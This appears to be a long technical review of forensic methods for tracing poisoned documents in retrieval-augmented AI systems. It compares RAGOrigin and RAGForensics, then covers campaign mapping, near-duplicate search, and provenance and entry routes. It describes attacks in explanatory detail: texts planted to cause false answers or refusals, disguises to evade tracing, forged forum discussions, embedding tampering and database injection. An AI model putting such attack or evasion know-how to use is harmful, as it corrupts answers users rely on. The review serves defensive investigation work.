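| AgentPoison | refusal | 80% / 54% | 2% / 3% | 0% / 0% |

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin perform similarly on texts planted to cause false answers, and RAGForensics is much simpler to build. But when the texts were planted to cause refusals, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of them on these two datasets, while RAGOrigin missed almost none. The other three datasets show the same gap.

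Zhang and colleagues blame the judge model. In their example, the judge identified a match between a planted text and the reported refusal but classified the text as harmless. The explanation it generated was that the text merely restated the question and the refusal was a standard disclaimer. The stopping rule probably made this worse, because every planted text the judge passes counts toward the K legitimate texts needed to end the search.

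A crude keyword check worked well for attacks that make the model refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues asked the model the question with each text as the only context and flagged the text if the response shared keywords with the incident answer. For the four refusal attacks, the check missed at most 9% of the planted texts on the two datasets and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the legitimate ones. It worked poorly for false answers, wrongly flagging up to 47% of the legitimate texts on Natural Questions. An operator who already uses RAGForensics could add the check for refusals only.

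All these refusals were unusually easy to recognise, however, because every attack aimed to make the model say that it could not provide false or misleading information, which a system would seldom say for any other reason. Real systems often have instructions to answer "I don't know" when the retrieved texts don't contain the answer, as the one in the RAGForensics tests did. If the reported answer is "I don't know", a block of irrelevant but legitimate texts will often reproduce it, and RAGOrigin could keep searching far down the ranking. One workaround, which neither paper tests, would be to add to every block a trusted text that answers the question. If the model still refuses, another text in the block is probably the cause.

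The percentages also describe a small number of texts per incident. On Natural Questions, a perplexity check that flagged nothing still labelled 50% to 64% of the texts correctly, so about that share of them must have been legitimate. With five planted texts per question, this implies a scope of roughly 10 to 14 texts. For the LIAR attack, RAGOrigin's 3% false positive rate then means that it wrongly flags about one legitimate text in every four incidents. After a serious incident, a person can therefore read all the texts instead of relying on either method's labels.

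### Cost, scale and several attackers

RAGOrigin took between 1.3 and 2.2 seconds per incident, compared with about 1.3 seconds for the RAG system to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a server with eight A800 GPUs, which can do many of the calculations at the same time, so a company with one GPU would probably wait longer. Calls to GPT-4o mini cost at most $0.0004 per incident. Zhang and colleagues describe the running time and cost of RAGForensics as similar. An operator could therefore run both methods on every credible complaint and have a person check the texts on which they disagree.

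The size of the knowledge base hardly affected RAGOrigin's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues merged the knowledge bases of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO into one of 16.7 million texts, RAGOrigin missed at most 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the legitimate ones. This is plausible because only the ranking step involves the whole knowledge base, so a larger one matters mainly if it contains more legitimate texts that closely resemble the question.

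The number of texts the attacker planted made little difference. RAGOrigin missed at most 3% of them when the number varied between 5 and 50 per question. When users worded the question differently from the attacker, it missed at most 2% and wrongly flagged at most 3%.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated several attackers at once, in three ways:

- Attackers used different methods on the same question, either all five false-answer attacks or all four refusal attacks. RAGOrigin missed none of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the legitimate ones.
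- They targeted different questions, and a user reported only one of the answers. RAGOrigin again missed none of the texts responsible and wrongly flagged at most 2%.
- They targeted the same question with different false answers, and a user again reported only one. RAGOrigin missed none of the texts responsible and wrongly flagged at most 3%.

In the last case, the search succeeds if it finds the texts that caused the reported answer. A text that another attacker planted to produce a different false answer would probably get a low generation score and could stay in the knowledge base. After removing the flagged texts, investigators should ask the question again and treat any new false answer as a new incident.

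### Attackers who know the method

In both papers, Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the tracing works and disguise their texts accordingly. They tried two kinds of disguise meant to mislead the judge in RAGForensics. RAGForensics still labelled at least 96.4% of the texts correctly, wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of the legitimate ones and missed at most 4.7% of the planted ones.

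Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against all nine attacks, combining each attack with each of three kinds of disguise. In these 27 tests on Natural Questions, RAGOrigin missed no planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the legitimate ones. RAGForensics did worse in the same tests, missing up to 13% of the texts planted for false answers. Against two further attacks, one of which works only when several planted texts appear together, RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of the planted texts.

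RAGOrigin should be hard to evade because an attacker who lowers a text's embedding similarity also lowers its rank, and the text must reach the top-K to do any harm. In a test that disguised planted texts to lower their generation score, that score fell, but the other two stayed high enough to separate the planted texts from the rest.

Even so, the same researchers designed both the method and the disguises, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. Shan and colleagues observe that stronger attacks routinely break new defences soon after their release. They propose tracing as a complement to defences, for use when they fail, but attackers can also adapt to a tracing method once it is widely used.

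### What the tests leave open

**RAGOrigin normally flags something, even if nobody planted anything.** Clustering into two groups always produces a higher-scoring group, and normalisation hides how low the original scores were. Suppose the scope contained only the legitimate texts L1 and L2 from the example. L1 has the higher embedding similarity, but L2 has the higher semantic correlation and generation score. L1's combined score would be −0.33 and L2's would be 0.33, so RAGOrigin would flag L2 even though its original scores have not changed.

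The clustering can also make the opposite error. If every text in the scope is planted, it puts some of them in the lower group and passes them as legitimate. This probably explains why, when Zhang and colleagues replaced the block-by-block search with a fixed top-K, their method missed 48% of the texts planted by the basic PoisonedRAG attack and 80% of those planted by Phantom on Natural Questions. The clustering works only because the search normally brings in legitimate texts for comparison.

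All the incidents in the main tests were successful attacks, so the false positive rates don't show what happens when the cause is an outdated manual. RAGOrigin would still divide the texts into two groups and would probably flag the manual. RAGForensics can return an empty list, but its judge would probably flag the manual too. Before removing anything, investigators should therefore check the original generation scores as well as doing the usual replays and history checks for each text.

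The RAGOrigin team ran the comparison, so they had a reason to show that the newer method was better, although the overlap between the two teams makes it less likely that they misused RAGForensics. On Natural Questions, the original tests found that RAGForensics wrongly flagged 0.4% to 1.6% of the legitimate texts, depending on the attack, while the later comparison found 4% to 5% for the corresponding attacks. The default retrievers differed, but the rate was still 3% to 4% when Zhang and colleagues switched back to the original one. On HotpotQA, the two papers roughly agree. A company should therefore measure the false positive rate on its own documents rather than rely on either paper's figure.

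**Independent replications are hard to find.** The closest is *Needle-in-RAG*, by Huining Cui and Wei Liu of the University of Technology Sydney, who reran RAGForensics and RAGOrigin on two datasets. Their character-level scores don't reliably show how many planted texts a method finds. The two methods scored within 0.01 of each other for every attack, and on Natural Questions the perplexity check scored about the same. Cui and Liu also applied RAGOrigin's scores only to passages already in the prompt, so they didn't test how well RAGOrigin finds planted texts lower in the ranking.

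**The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026.** GPT-4o mini wrote most of the answers, and Zhang and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. RAGOrigin's results barely changed between these models, but more cautious models may mainly decline to answer, as GPT-5 mini did in *Needle-in-RAG*. If they decline in ordinary words, the investigator has only an "I don't know" to trace, and there are no published results for either method on tracing such a response.

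**Neither method covers untargeted poisoning**, where any wrong answer suits the attacker. Both start from the reported answer, so if each planted text promotes a different error, they may find only one of the texts. Investigators would then have to check the claims in the high-ranking texts against outside sources. Zhang and colleagues also limit RAGOrigin to single questions, so it may miss the source of a false claim that entered earlier in a conversation.

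## How far does the planting reach beyond the reported question?

Suppose an attacker planted five texts for each of 100 questions, and a user reports one bad answer. A perfect trace removes the five texts behind that answer and leaves the other 495 in the knowledge base, because the tracing methods look only at texts that rank high for the reported question. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned several questions at once, they scored RAGOrigin only on the reported one, so the texts planted for the others didn't count as missed.

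To find the rest of the campaign, investigators have to work outward from a confirmed planted document, and they can start by reading all of it. In one of the disguises that Zhang and colleagues tried against RAGOrigin, each planted text carried a second text aimed at a different question. The second text was meant to confuse the tracing, but an investigator who reads it also finds another target question to follow up.

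### A network mapped from two articles

The most detailed published example of this kind of search comes from the open web. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) maps a Chinese network that sells generative engine optimisation (GEO), a service that publishes articles so that AI assistants will find and repeat them. These articles are paid promotion and some may be accurate, but the investigator has the same problem of starting with a few known documents and finding the others from the same party.

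The team bought two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, so it knew for certain that the accounts publishing them belonged to the network. It then repeated these steps:

1. Collect the articles of a known account and have a language model pick out the names of the clients they promote.
2. Keep only names that are specific and rare in ordinary writing.
3. Search the platforms for each name and list every account with that name in a title.
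4. Accept an account if it was active in 2025 or later and shows at least one sign of coordination. The signs are promoting several clients, sharing a title with another account for the same client, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
5. Go back to step 1 with the accepted accounts.

Tang and colleagues found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. They analysed 1,985 of them and classed 466,357 articles from those accounts as promotional. Only 11% of these articles had an identified client's name in the title, so a search for names alone would have missed most of them. The researchers found the rest by using the names to find accounts, then checking what else those accounts had published.

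The team stopped searching a platform once new members of the network made up less than 15% of the accounts returned, averaged over five searches. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the figure had fallen to 9.2%. Even so, the team estimated that it had found only about 66% of the Bilibili accounts that name searches could reach, so a low rate of new finds doesn't show that a search is nearly complete.

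That estimate comes from a method called Chao2, which ecologists use to count animals they haven't seen. In its basic form,

$$\hat N = N + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $N$ is the number of items found, $f_1$ the number that turned up in exactly one search and $f_2$ the number that turned up in exactly two. If an investigator has found 60 planted documents, 20 of them in one search and 10 in two, the estimate is 60 + 400/20 = 80. Many single finds suggest that many more documents escaped every search. The estimate tends to be too low, and it leaves out documents that no search of this kind could reach.

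It is less clear how well the team's rule avoids flagging innocent accounts. A person who labelled 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing the coordination signals judged that 65 belonged to the network and 7 did not. The rule flagged 60 of the 65 and 5 of the 7. Its precision was 92.3%, compared with 90.3% for flagging all 72. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven accounts are too few to measure how often the rule errs, but such a rule alone does not justify deleting documents.

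No published study of RAG knowledge bases appears to have measured recall for a whole campaign, meaning the share of one party's planted documents that an investigation recovers. Tang and colleagues come closest, but their figures are for accounts rather than documents, and nobody outside the network knows how many accounts it contains.

### What each link catches and misses

An operator investigating its own knowledge base can usually follow more links than an outsider can, because it controls the upload records.

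| Link | What it catches | What it misses or wrongly includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same account | Everything uploaded under one name, on any subject | Misses other accounts. Includes honest work if the attacker took over a colleague's account. |
| Same upload batch | Documents loaded together by one script or import | Misses later uploads. Includes legitimate files from the same import. |
| Same web domain | Other pages on a site the attacker runs | Misses copies elsewhere. Includes nearly everything on a large platform such as Reddit. |
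| Same time window | Bursts of uploads from several accounts | Misses slow planting. Includes whatever else arrived on a busy day. |
| File metadata | Files with the same author name, template or software | Misses pasted text and files whose metadata the attacker removed. Includes users of a common template. |
| Repeated wording | Copies and light edits, whoever uploaded them | Misses paraphrases and translations. Includes standard disclaimers. |
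| Repeated false claim | Paraphrases of the same falsehood | Misses planted texts that make other claims. Includes articles that refute this one. |
| Nearby embeddings | Texts on the same subject in other words | Misses texts on other subjects. Includes legitimate documents on this one. |

Starting from one account may uncover only a small part of the campaign. In the Chinese network, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one bicycle brand, or about six each. Accounts also came and went, and 56% of those that joined in 2025 published no promotional article in the last 60 days of the study.

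Timing can connect accounts that have nothing else in common. After one Bilibili account posted about a client, the median wait until another did so was 24 hours, compared with 90 hours if the posts had come at random times. For some pairs of accounts on different platforms, the median delay between an article and its copy was 32 minutes. A window of a day or two around each confirmed upload therefore seems a sensible place to start searching.

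Attackers can avoid both signals. *TeleTwin* (2026), which reviews research on coordinated accounts, warns that language models now make it easy to avoid surface signals such as many accounts pushing the same content at once. A model can write 50 versions of a text as easily as one, and a script can spread the uploads over months. Links the attacker can't see, such as login records, are probably the hardest to avoid.

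Searching for nearby embeddings has worked well, but on the narrower task of finding planted texts among those retrieved for one question. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases from three attacks and three datasets. In 896, the planted texts retrieved for a question were closer to each other than to the legitimate texts. Texts planted for the same question naturally resemble each other, so this result is little evidence that the search would find texts planted for other questions. *CamoDocs* (2026) also describes an attack that deliberately scatters the embeddings of its planted texts.

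Since every kind of link brings in some legitimate documents, investigators should normally look for two different kinds before they quarantine anything. Sharing both an account and a false claim is strong evidence, while sharing only a date and a subject is weak. Even when the link to an account is well supported, some of the account's documents may be legitimate. Among the accounts that Tang and colleagues' rule accepted, 51 were genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles alongside their reporting.

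### Searching for near-duplicates

Attackers often reuse their own text. In the Chinese network, the most common title pattern, a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. To find such copies, software cuts each text into overlapping sequences of words or characters, called *shingles*, and measures how many of them two texts share. The usual measure is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of shingles in both texts divided by the number in either:

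$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The sentence "Tim Cook joined OpenAI as chief executive in 2024" contains seven three-word sequences. If the attacker changes only the year, the new sentence shares six of them. Together, the two sentences contain eight distinct sequences, so their similarity is 6/8 = 0.75. The sentence "In 2024 OpenAI made Tim Cook its chief executive" makes the same false claim but shares no three-word sequence with the original, so its similarity is 0. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a standard data-mining textbook, stresses that the measure compares characters and doesn't capture meaning.

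Small edits lower the similarity between two texts most when the texts are short. A 30-word passage, the length PoisonedRAG uses, has 28 three-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle changes three of them and lowers the similarity to 0.81. Changing four words, spaced well apart, lowers it to 0.40.

Comparing the full sets of shingles is slow for large collections, so software first shrinks them with a method called *MinHash*. In principle, the method puts all possible shingles in a random order and notes which of each text's shingles comes first. The chance that two texts have the same first shingle equals their Jaccard similarity, because any shingle in the two texts combined is equally likely to come first, and the texts agree only if that shingle is in both. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each text a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures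 agree estimates the similarity. In the textbook's example, a 1,000-byte signature replaces a 200,000-byte set of shingles, and the estimate is usually within a few percent of the true similarity.

A further step, *banding*, avoids comparing every pair of signatures. The software divides each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. If the texts have similarity $s$, they agree on a whole band with probability $s^r$ and fail to agree on any band with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. The chance that the software finds the pair is therefore

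$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With 20 bands of 5 numbers each, a copy with similarity 0.8 matches on any given band with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.328$. The chance that it matches on none of the 20, and the software misses it, is $0.672^{20}$, or about 0.0004. A paraphrase with similarity 0.3 matches on a given band with probability only 0.0024, so the software finds it about 5% of the time.

| Similarity | Found with 20 bands of 5 | Found with 50 bands of 2 |
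| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% | almost 100% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 99.98% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 39% |

The 30-word passage with four changed words has a similarity of 0.4, so the usual setting would miss it four times out of five. Using 50 bands of 2 would almost certainly find it, but also return 39% of the texts with a similarity of 0.1. Castillo's *Locality-Sensitive Hashing (LSH)* notes that using 15 bands of 5 instead of 20 has the opposite effect, giving fewer false alarms but more misses.

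An investigator can often avoid the trade-off by skipping banding and comparing each confirmed planted text with every chunk. With 20 confirmed texts and a million chunks, that takes 20 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can make directly from the signatures in minutes. Banding was designed for finding similar pairs anywhere in a collection, and a million chunks form about 500 billion pairs, so it is still useful for finding groups of near-identical chunks that nobody suspects yet.

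Jaccard similarity can miss planted text inside a longer document. If a 400-word chunk contains the 30-word passage unchanged, only 28 of the chunk's 398 three-word sequences match, a similarity of 0.07. A better measure is the share of the planted text's three-word sequences that appear in the chunk, which is 100% here. Before any of these searches, the software should make capitals, spaces and punctuation uniform, or trivial edits will hide copies.

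### Searching by meaning and by claim

To find paraphrases, investigators can embed each planted text and search the index for the closest chunks. Searching with the false claim written as one short sentence often works better, because a planted text usually contains other material that shifts its embedding away from the claim's.

Either search will return many legitimate documents. "Tim Cook is not the CEO of OpenAI" and "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" are likely to have similar embeddings, so an article correcting the falsehood may rank as high as a planted text. A judge model or a person then has to sort the results by whether each asserts the claim, denies it, or reports that someone else made it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar approach on a larger scale, in which disinformation researchers use language models to group thousands of posts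 by the story they tell instead of checking every post separately.

A document that denies a claim can still be part of the campaign. Until August 2026, most of the articles about the bicycle brand ranked it above its rivals, often as the "king" in a hierarchy of one king and four queens. The format changed abruptly in early September, when 71 of 80 articles took other forms, mostly "corrections" that called such rankings or AI answers misleading and then presented the brand's supposedly real standing. An investigator who assumed that every article disputing the rankings was legitimate would have missed these corrections.

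A document that asserts the falsehood may come from an honest colleague who believed the false answer from the incident and copied it into a report. That report needs correcting, but its author isn't part of the campaign and their other documents aren't suspect.

Searching for the reported false claim can't find planted texts that make a different one. Asking who benefits helps find those. Tang and colleagues could search for client names because an advertisement has to name what it sells, and a fraudster's texts will need a product, phone number or web address. Attacks that only cause refusals may have no such common element, in which case the investigator has to rely on upload records and wording.

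### Networks of false websites

If a knowledge base includes pages from the web, one planted page may belong to a network of sites that publish the same falsehoods. Blocking the known sites may not be enough to keep those falsehoods out of answers. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, tested blocking on Claude Sonnet 5 with a list of 191 sites. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, and the brief doesn't establish where the claim in the remaining answers came from. It may well have been available on sites that weren't on the list.

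An investigator who followed only the Chinese network's accounts or domains would have missed copies of its pages on other sites. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that nine AI assistants cited for questions about its clients' products. The share rose to 7.2% when Tang and colleagues added pages with matching titles or bylines, and to 20% when they added every page that named the client, though that last figure includes genuine coverage. Most of the assistants reached the network mainly through copies on sites the team had not searched.

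How often such networks affect answers depends a lot on the questions. GDI chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover, and both Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claims in about 70% of answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots did well, but some search engine AI summaries warranted more caution.

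It is also hard to show that a network's owners were aiming at AI systems. Miller's *AI Manipulation* presents tests of five models, using stories from a sanctioned Russian influence operation, as evidence of poisoning. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that the models went along with the stories about one time in six, but rejects the conclusion that Russia built the websites to fool AI. An operator can remove a false page without settling that dispute, but it matters more when the operator decides whether to call the incident an attack.

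### Finding the answers that planted text changed

Investigators can also use each confirmed planted chunk to find harmed users. They search the trace records for every past prompt that contained the chunk, an earlier version of it, or identical text under another identifier. This *reverse lookup* can't rely on the citations in answers, because they can miss some sources. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

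The investigator should read the recorded outputs rather than ask the old questions again, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. The answers ranged from reporting no evidence of it to stating it as fact.

If the lookup returns 1,200 answers and 300 of them state the planted claim, the users who received those 300 need a correction whether or not the chunk caused the error, so the correction shouldn't wait for replays. The other 900 are harder to assess, because the planted text may have caused a refusal, suppressed a warning or biased the answer without introducing a false statement. The investigator can replay each of these prompts once without the planted chunks and have a judge model compare the new answer with the recorded one. If 150 differ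 in meaning, many of those differences will probably be random variation. To check, the investigator can replay each of the 150 prompts ten times with the chunks and ten times without, which takes another 3,000 model calls. For medical or financial questions, it is worth running all twenty replays per prompt from the start.

The judge model doesn't need to be large if the answers are short and factual. Zhang and colleagues tried nine judge models for matching answers in RAGOrigin, and the error rates varied by no more than about one percentage point. Judging whether an answer has become one-sided is harder, so people should check a sample of those decisions.

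The lookup also widens the search for planted documents, because each affected question is a new starting point for RAGForensics or RAGOrigin. These may find more planted texts, which lead to more past answers. Starting from answers can also reveal sources that other links miss. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the assistants cited 29 accounts on one platform that the search by client name had not reached, and 12 of them met the rule for belonging to the network.

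Corrections should go first to people who may act on the false answer, such as a patient asking about a dose or a customer about to make a payment. If a software agent used the answer, someone also has to check what the agent did next. A useful correction quotes the false statement, shows when the user received it and gives the right one, since a notice that "some answers may have been inaccurate" leaves people guessing which answers were wrong. If the trace records are incomplete, the operator may have to notify everyone who had access to the planted document.

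### Reporting the incident to authorities

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to Article 73 of the EU AI Act as the reporting rule for AI incidents. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A wrong product recommendation would rarely qualify, but a poisoned hospital assistant that recommended a dangerous dose might.

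The EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging duties, so probably few operators have to report under Article 73 yet. A provider whose system has seriously hurt someone should still get legal advice rather than rely on the postponement.

Data protection law is more likely to apply now. If an injected instruction made the system reveal personal data, the company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. The reverse lookup helps identify them because the recorded prompts show whose data the model received. Hospitals, energy suppliers and other organisations covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, may also have to send an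 early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident.

These deadlines will often pass before anyone has found the full extent of the campaign, so the first report has to separate confirmed planted documents from suspected ones. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect a company that can't see inside its model to offer only a partial reconstruction and a probable cause. The company can state how many past answers it has checked and how many remain, and update those figures as the search continues.

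## Where did the planted documents come from, and how did they get in?

To find and close the entry route, the operator has to work backwards from a confirmed planted chunk to where the text entered the knowledge base and, if possible, to whoever wrote it. The trace record of the incident answer is only the starting point, because it shows what the model read but not how the text got in.

### From the chunk back to an account

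Suppose a shop copies its staff wiki into a knowledge base every night. The shop's assistant has been sending customers to a fraudster's refund page, and replays have confirmed that one chunk is the cause.

A chunk's record should name the document version it came from and its position in that version. *ReqGenX* (2026), a research system for software requirements, lists a document identifier, source file and section for every chunk, which would lead an investigator to the file but not to a particular version of it. If the record doesn't identify a source, the investigator can search the saved documents for the chunk's wording, but this works only if one of them still contains it.

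The next step is to trace the *ingestion job*, the software run that read the document, split it into chunks and stored them. Its record should list every input and output, the time and the software version. Without that record, index snapshots can still narrow down the date. If the chunk is missing from the 3 March snapshot but present in the 10 March one, it was added between those dates. It also helps to store separate hashes of the original file and its extracted text, as the system in *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) does. If the refund page is right in the file but wrong in the extracted text, something changed the text after the author finished the file.

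The job may have received the document from an upload form, a crawler, or a *connector*, which is software that copies documents from another system such as a wiki. The job record should show which of these supplied it, the address requested, any redirects, and the time. Otherwise the investigator may not be able to tell whether somebody uploaded the document or the system fetched it automatically.

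To check a document's source, the investigator needs the wiki's revision number or a saved copy of the web page. Without either, the investigator can see only the current version, which the attacker may have changed back.

The last step is to find the account that wrote the text. The ingestion log may name only the connector's account, so every wiki page seems to come from "wiki-sync". The wiki's revision history records the editor's name, and the company's sign-in log records the device and network address. Different departments may run these systems, and their logs may expire long before anyone notices a false answer.

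### Writing the chain down

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general format for such chains in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes three kinds of thing. *Entities* include documents and chunks, *activities* include edits and ingestion jobs, and *agents* are the people, organisations or software that bear some responsibility. In the shop's case, the record might read:

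- Chunk 4 *was generated by* the ingestion job of 7 March.
- The job *used* version 18 of the refunds page.
- Chunk 4 *was derived from* version 18.
- Version 18 *was attributed to* the account "m.jones".
- The job *was associated with* "wiki-sync", which *acted on behalf of* the IT department.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a similar investigation in an invented example. A blogger named Betty spots an apparent error in a newspaper's crime chart. She uses the provenance record to identify Derek, who made the chart, and Chart Generators Inc, the company he was working for. The primer treats each version of a web page as a separate entity linked to the page in general, which an investigator needs when a page keeps changing.

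The statement about derivation is needed because one job can read 400 documents and write 9,000 chunks. If the record shows only that the job used version 18 and generated chunk 4, the chunk could have come from any of the 400 documents. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting doesn't derive from that paint, even though the artist used it. Software therefore has to record the source of each chunk as it cuts the document.

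PROV doesn't protect the records from tampering. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, maps its records onto PROV's relations and seals them so that nobody can alter them without being detected. Commercial services typically return the source address of each retrieved text, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it compared, including AWS, OpenAI and Google, offered cryptographic provenance for the documents being searched.

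### What the entry routes look like in the records

| Route | What the records tend to show | What can look the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openly editable source | An edit by an outside account, then a routine connector run | An honest mistake by a volunteer |
| Crawled web page | A fetch from an outside address, with no internal author | A reputable site that somebody has hacked |
| User upload | An upload request with an account, a session and a file | A user passing on a false document in good faith |
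| Compromised account | A valid account, with a new device, location or access token shortly before | An employee who is travelling or has a new laptop |
| Insider | A valid account, the usual device and permitted access | Malware on that person's computer |
| Direct write to the database | A chunk with no matching document version or ingestion job | A restored backup or a gap in the logs |

An upload form is a way in, while "insider" describes who used it, so an incident can match more than one row.

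Text planted in **editable sources** may be gone by the time anyone looks. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes this problem in an open-source support chatbot that took in official documentation, GitHub issues and Stack Overflow threads. An attacker could use several fake accounts to post a complete discussion just before a scheduled ingestion run, then delete it afterwards. The forum's moderators might never see it, but the chatbot would keep its copy because nothing passed deletions on to the database. An investigator should compare the times of posts, edits and deletions with the ingestion schedule. A discussion that existed for only twenty minutes around a run deserves a closer look, although people also delete posts for ordinary reasons.

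Ask Astro's records could also name the wrong author. The software joined each GitHub issue and its comments into one text, with the title, date and username at the top. An attacker could imitate this layout inside a comment to forge an entire discussion, including posts under the names of the vendor's staff. A second bug deleted everything between the first appearance of one standard phrase and the last appearance of another, so a commenter could remove earlier parts of a discussion from the stored copy. The project has since fixed the problem. Because the text of a chunk can be forged in this way, investigators should take an author's name only from the source system's own data.

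**Direct writes** bypass the ingestion process and may leave no trace in its logs. In February 2026, an autonomous hacking agent from the security firm CodeWall broke into Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started without a login and had read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. It used SQL injection, which hides database commands in ordinary input. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists 3.68 million RAG chunks among the data the agent could reach. AI Directory reports that McKinsey found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data.

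To check whether anyone altered a chunk, the operator can process the source documents again with the recorded software and settings, then compare the resulting chunks with those in the store. A stored chunk that matches none of the new ones may have been written directly to the database. If the database's change log was switched on, it should show when the chunk was written and from which database account.

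Some databases don't require an attacker to break in. In April 2025 UpGuard, a security company, found 1,170 installations of the vector database Chroma that anyone could reach over the internet, and 406 of them returned data without a login. UpGuard tested only reading, so the survey doesn't show how many also accepted changes without a login.

An attacker with write access can also leave the text alone and change only its embedding, so that a harmless-looking chunk outranks the right one. Recomputing the embedding from the text should expose this, but the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the check has to tolerate small differences. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested a tolerance set to accept the normal differences between a full-precision embedding model and a compressed version of it. For 98% to 100% of the questions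 whose right passage normally ranked first, an attacker could then have put another passage on top without failing the check. An investigator can avoid choosing a tolerance by replacing the stored embedding with a fresh one and repeating the search. If the chunk falls far down the ranking, either somebody changed the embedding or the operator has changed the embedding model.

**Insiders** may need to change only one number in a genuine document. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) changed a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000, and the embeddings before and after had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical. A search for unusual embeddings would almost certainly miss this edit. Comparing the two document versions shows it immediately, along with the account that saved the second one.

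### Finding the way in from the program's code

Sometimes the records don't identify the planted document. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, describe a case in GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that searches the web and a user's own documents and then writes a report. A user complained of false information in a report on Nvidia's share price. The log showed the research plan, the web pages visited and the calls to the language model. These entries ruled out a model error and a manipulated web page, leaving the knowledge base as the remaining possible source, but they didn't identify the file or the function that had read it.

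The analyst found 1,895 calls in the source code through which untrusted content might have entered. She or he ruled out some by matching the log's messages to the code that prints them, but 1,518 remained. Checking one call could mean following a variable through several functions to learn whether it held a document, a web page or something irrelevant, so checking them all would have taken hours.

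Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to shorten this search. It works on the source code without running the program:

1. Origin follows the data returned by every call through the program's variables and functions, a technique called *taint analysis*.
2. The developers label the functions that exchange data with something outside the program, such as a web page or the language model, or with its own knowledge base or memory. In GPT-Researcher, 41 of 607 functions received a label.
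3. Rules spread these labels along the data paths and sort functions into groups according to whether they receive input, plan and act, read or write stored information, or assemble prompts. Functions that fit none of these go into a group marked unknown.
4. The analyst asks which paths connect two or more groups, then picks a likely start and end point from the result and asks for the exact paths between them.

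For the Nvidia report, the analyst asked for paths that led from stored information into a prompt and from there to an action. Origin returned 135 functions, but only eight handled stored information. Three of these looked like document loaders, one for local files, one for cloud files and one for data in memory. The user kept the documents locally, so the analyst chose the local loader as the start and the function that wrote the PDF report as the end. Origin found four paths between them, and one matched the attack.

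Cai and colleagues used Origin on eight attacks against five applications, and each time it left only the correct candidate. The first query reduced the data-flow graph they had to consider by 64% to 94%. Even though the researchers gave them the correct start and end points, two of three established code analysis tools failed on all eight attacks, and the third succeeded on one.

These figures are weak evidence of how an outside analyst would fare. Cai and colleagues did the investigations themselves, and the four people they recruited tested only the labelling step. The reduction is measured in points in the data-flow graph, not lines of code or hours of work. Origin also sorted functions with precision and recall between 70% and 88%, so a query could leave out the relevant function.

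Origin is meant for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, such as a RAG system that always searches and then answers. In agents such as OpenClaw, the model chooses the next tool at runtime, so the code alone usually can't show which tool brought in the planted text. An exception is an attack that enters before the model starts choosing tools and takes effect after it has finished. Origin handled one such attack in SWE-agent, a programming assistant that had read malicious instructions in a GitHub issue.

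Despite their similar names, Origin and RAGOrigin do different jobs. RAGOrigin compares texts in the knowledge base and flags those that seem to have caused an answer. Origin identifies a line of code where outside content came in, without judging any text. In the Nvidia case, that line was the call that loaded a document from disk. If the program had logged the file name there, the analyst would know which file to remove. If not, Origin shows the developers where to add a log entry, which helps only with the next incident. RAGOrigin could then look for the planted text, provided the investigator has a searchable copy of the knowledge base.

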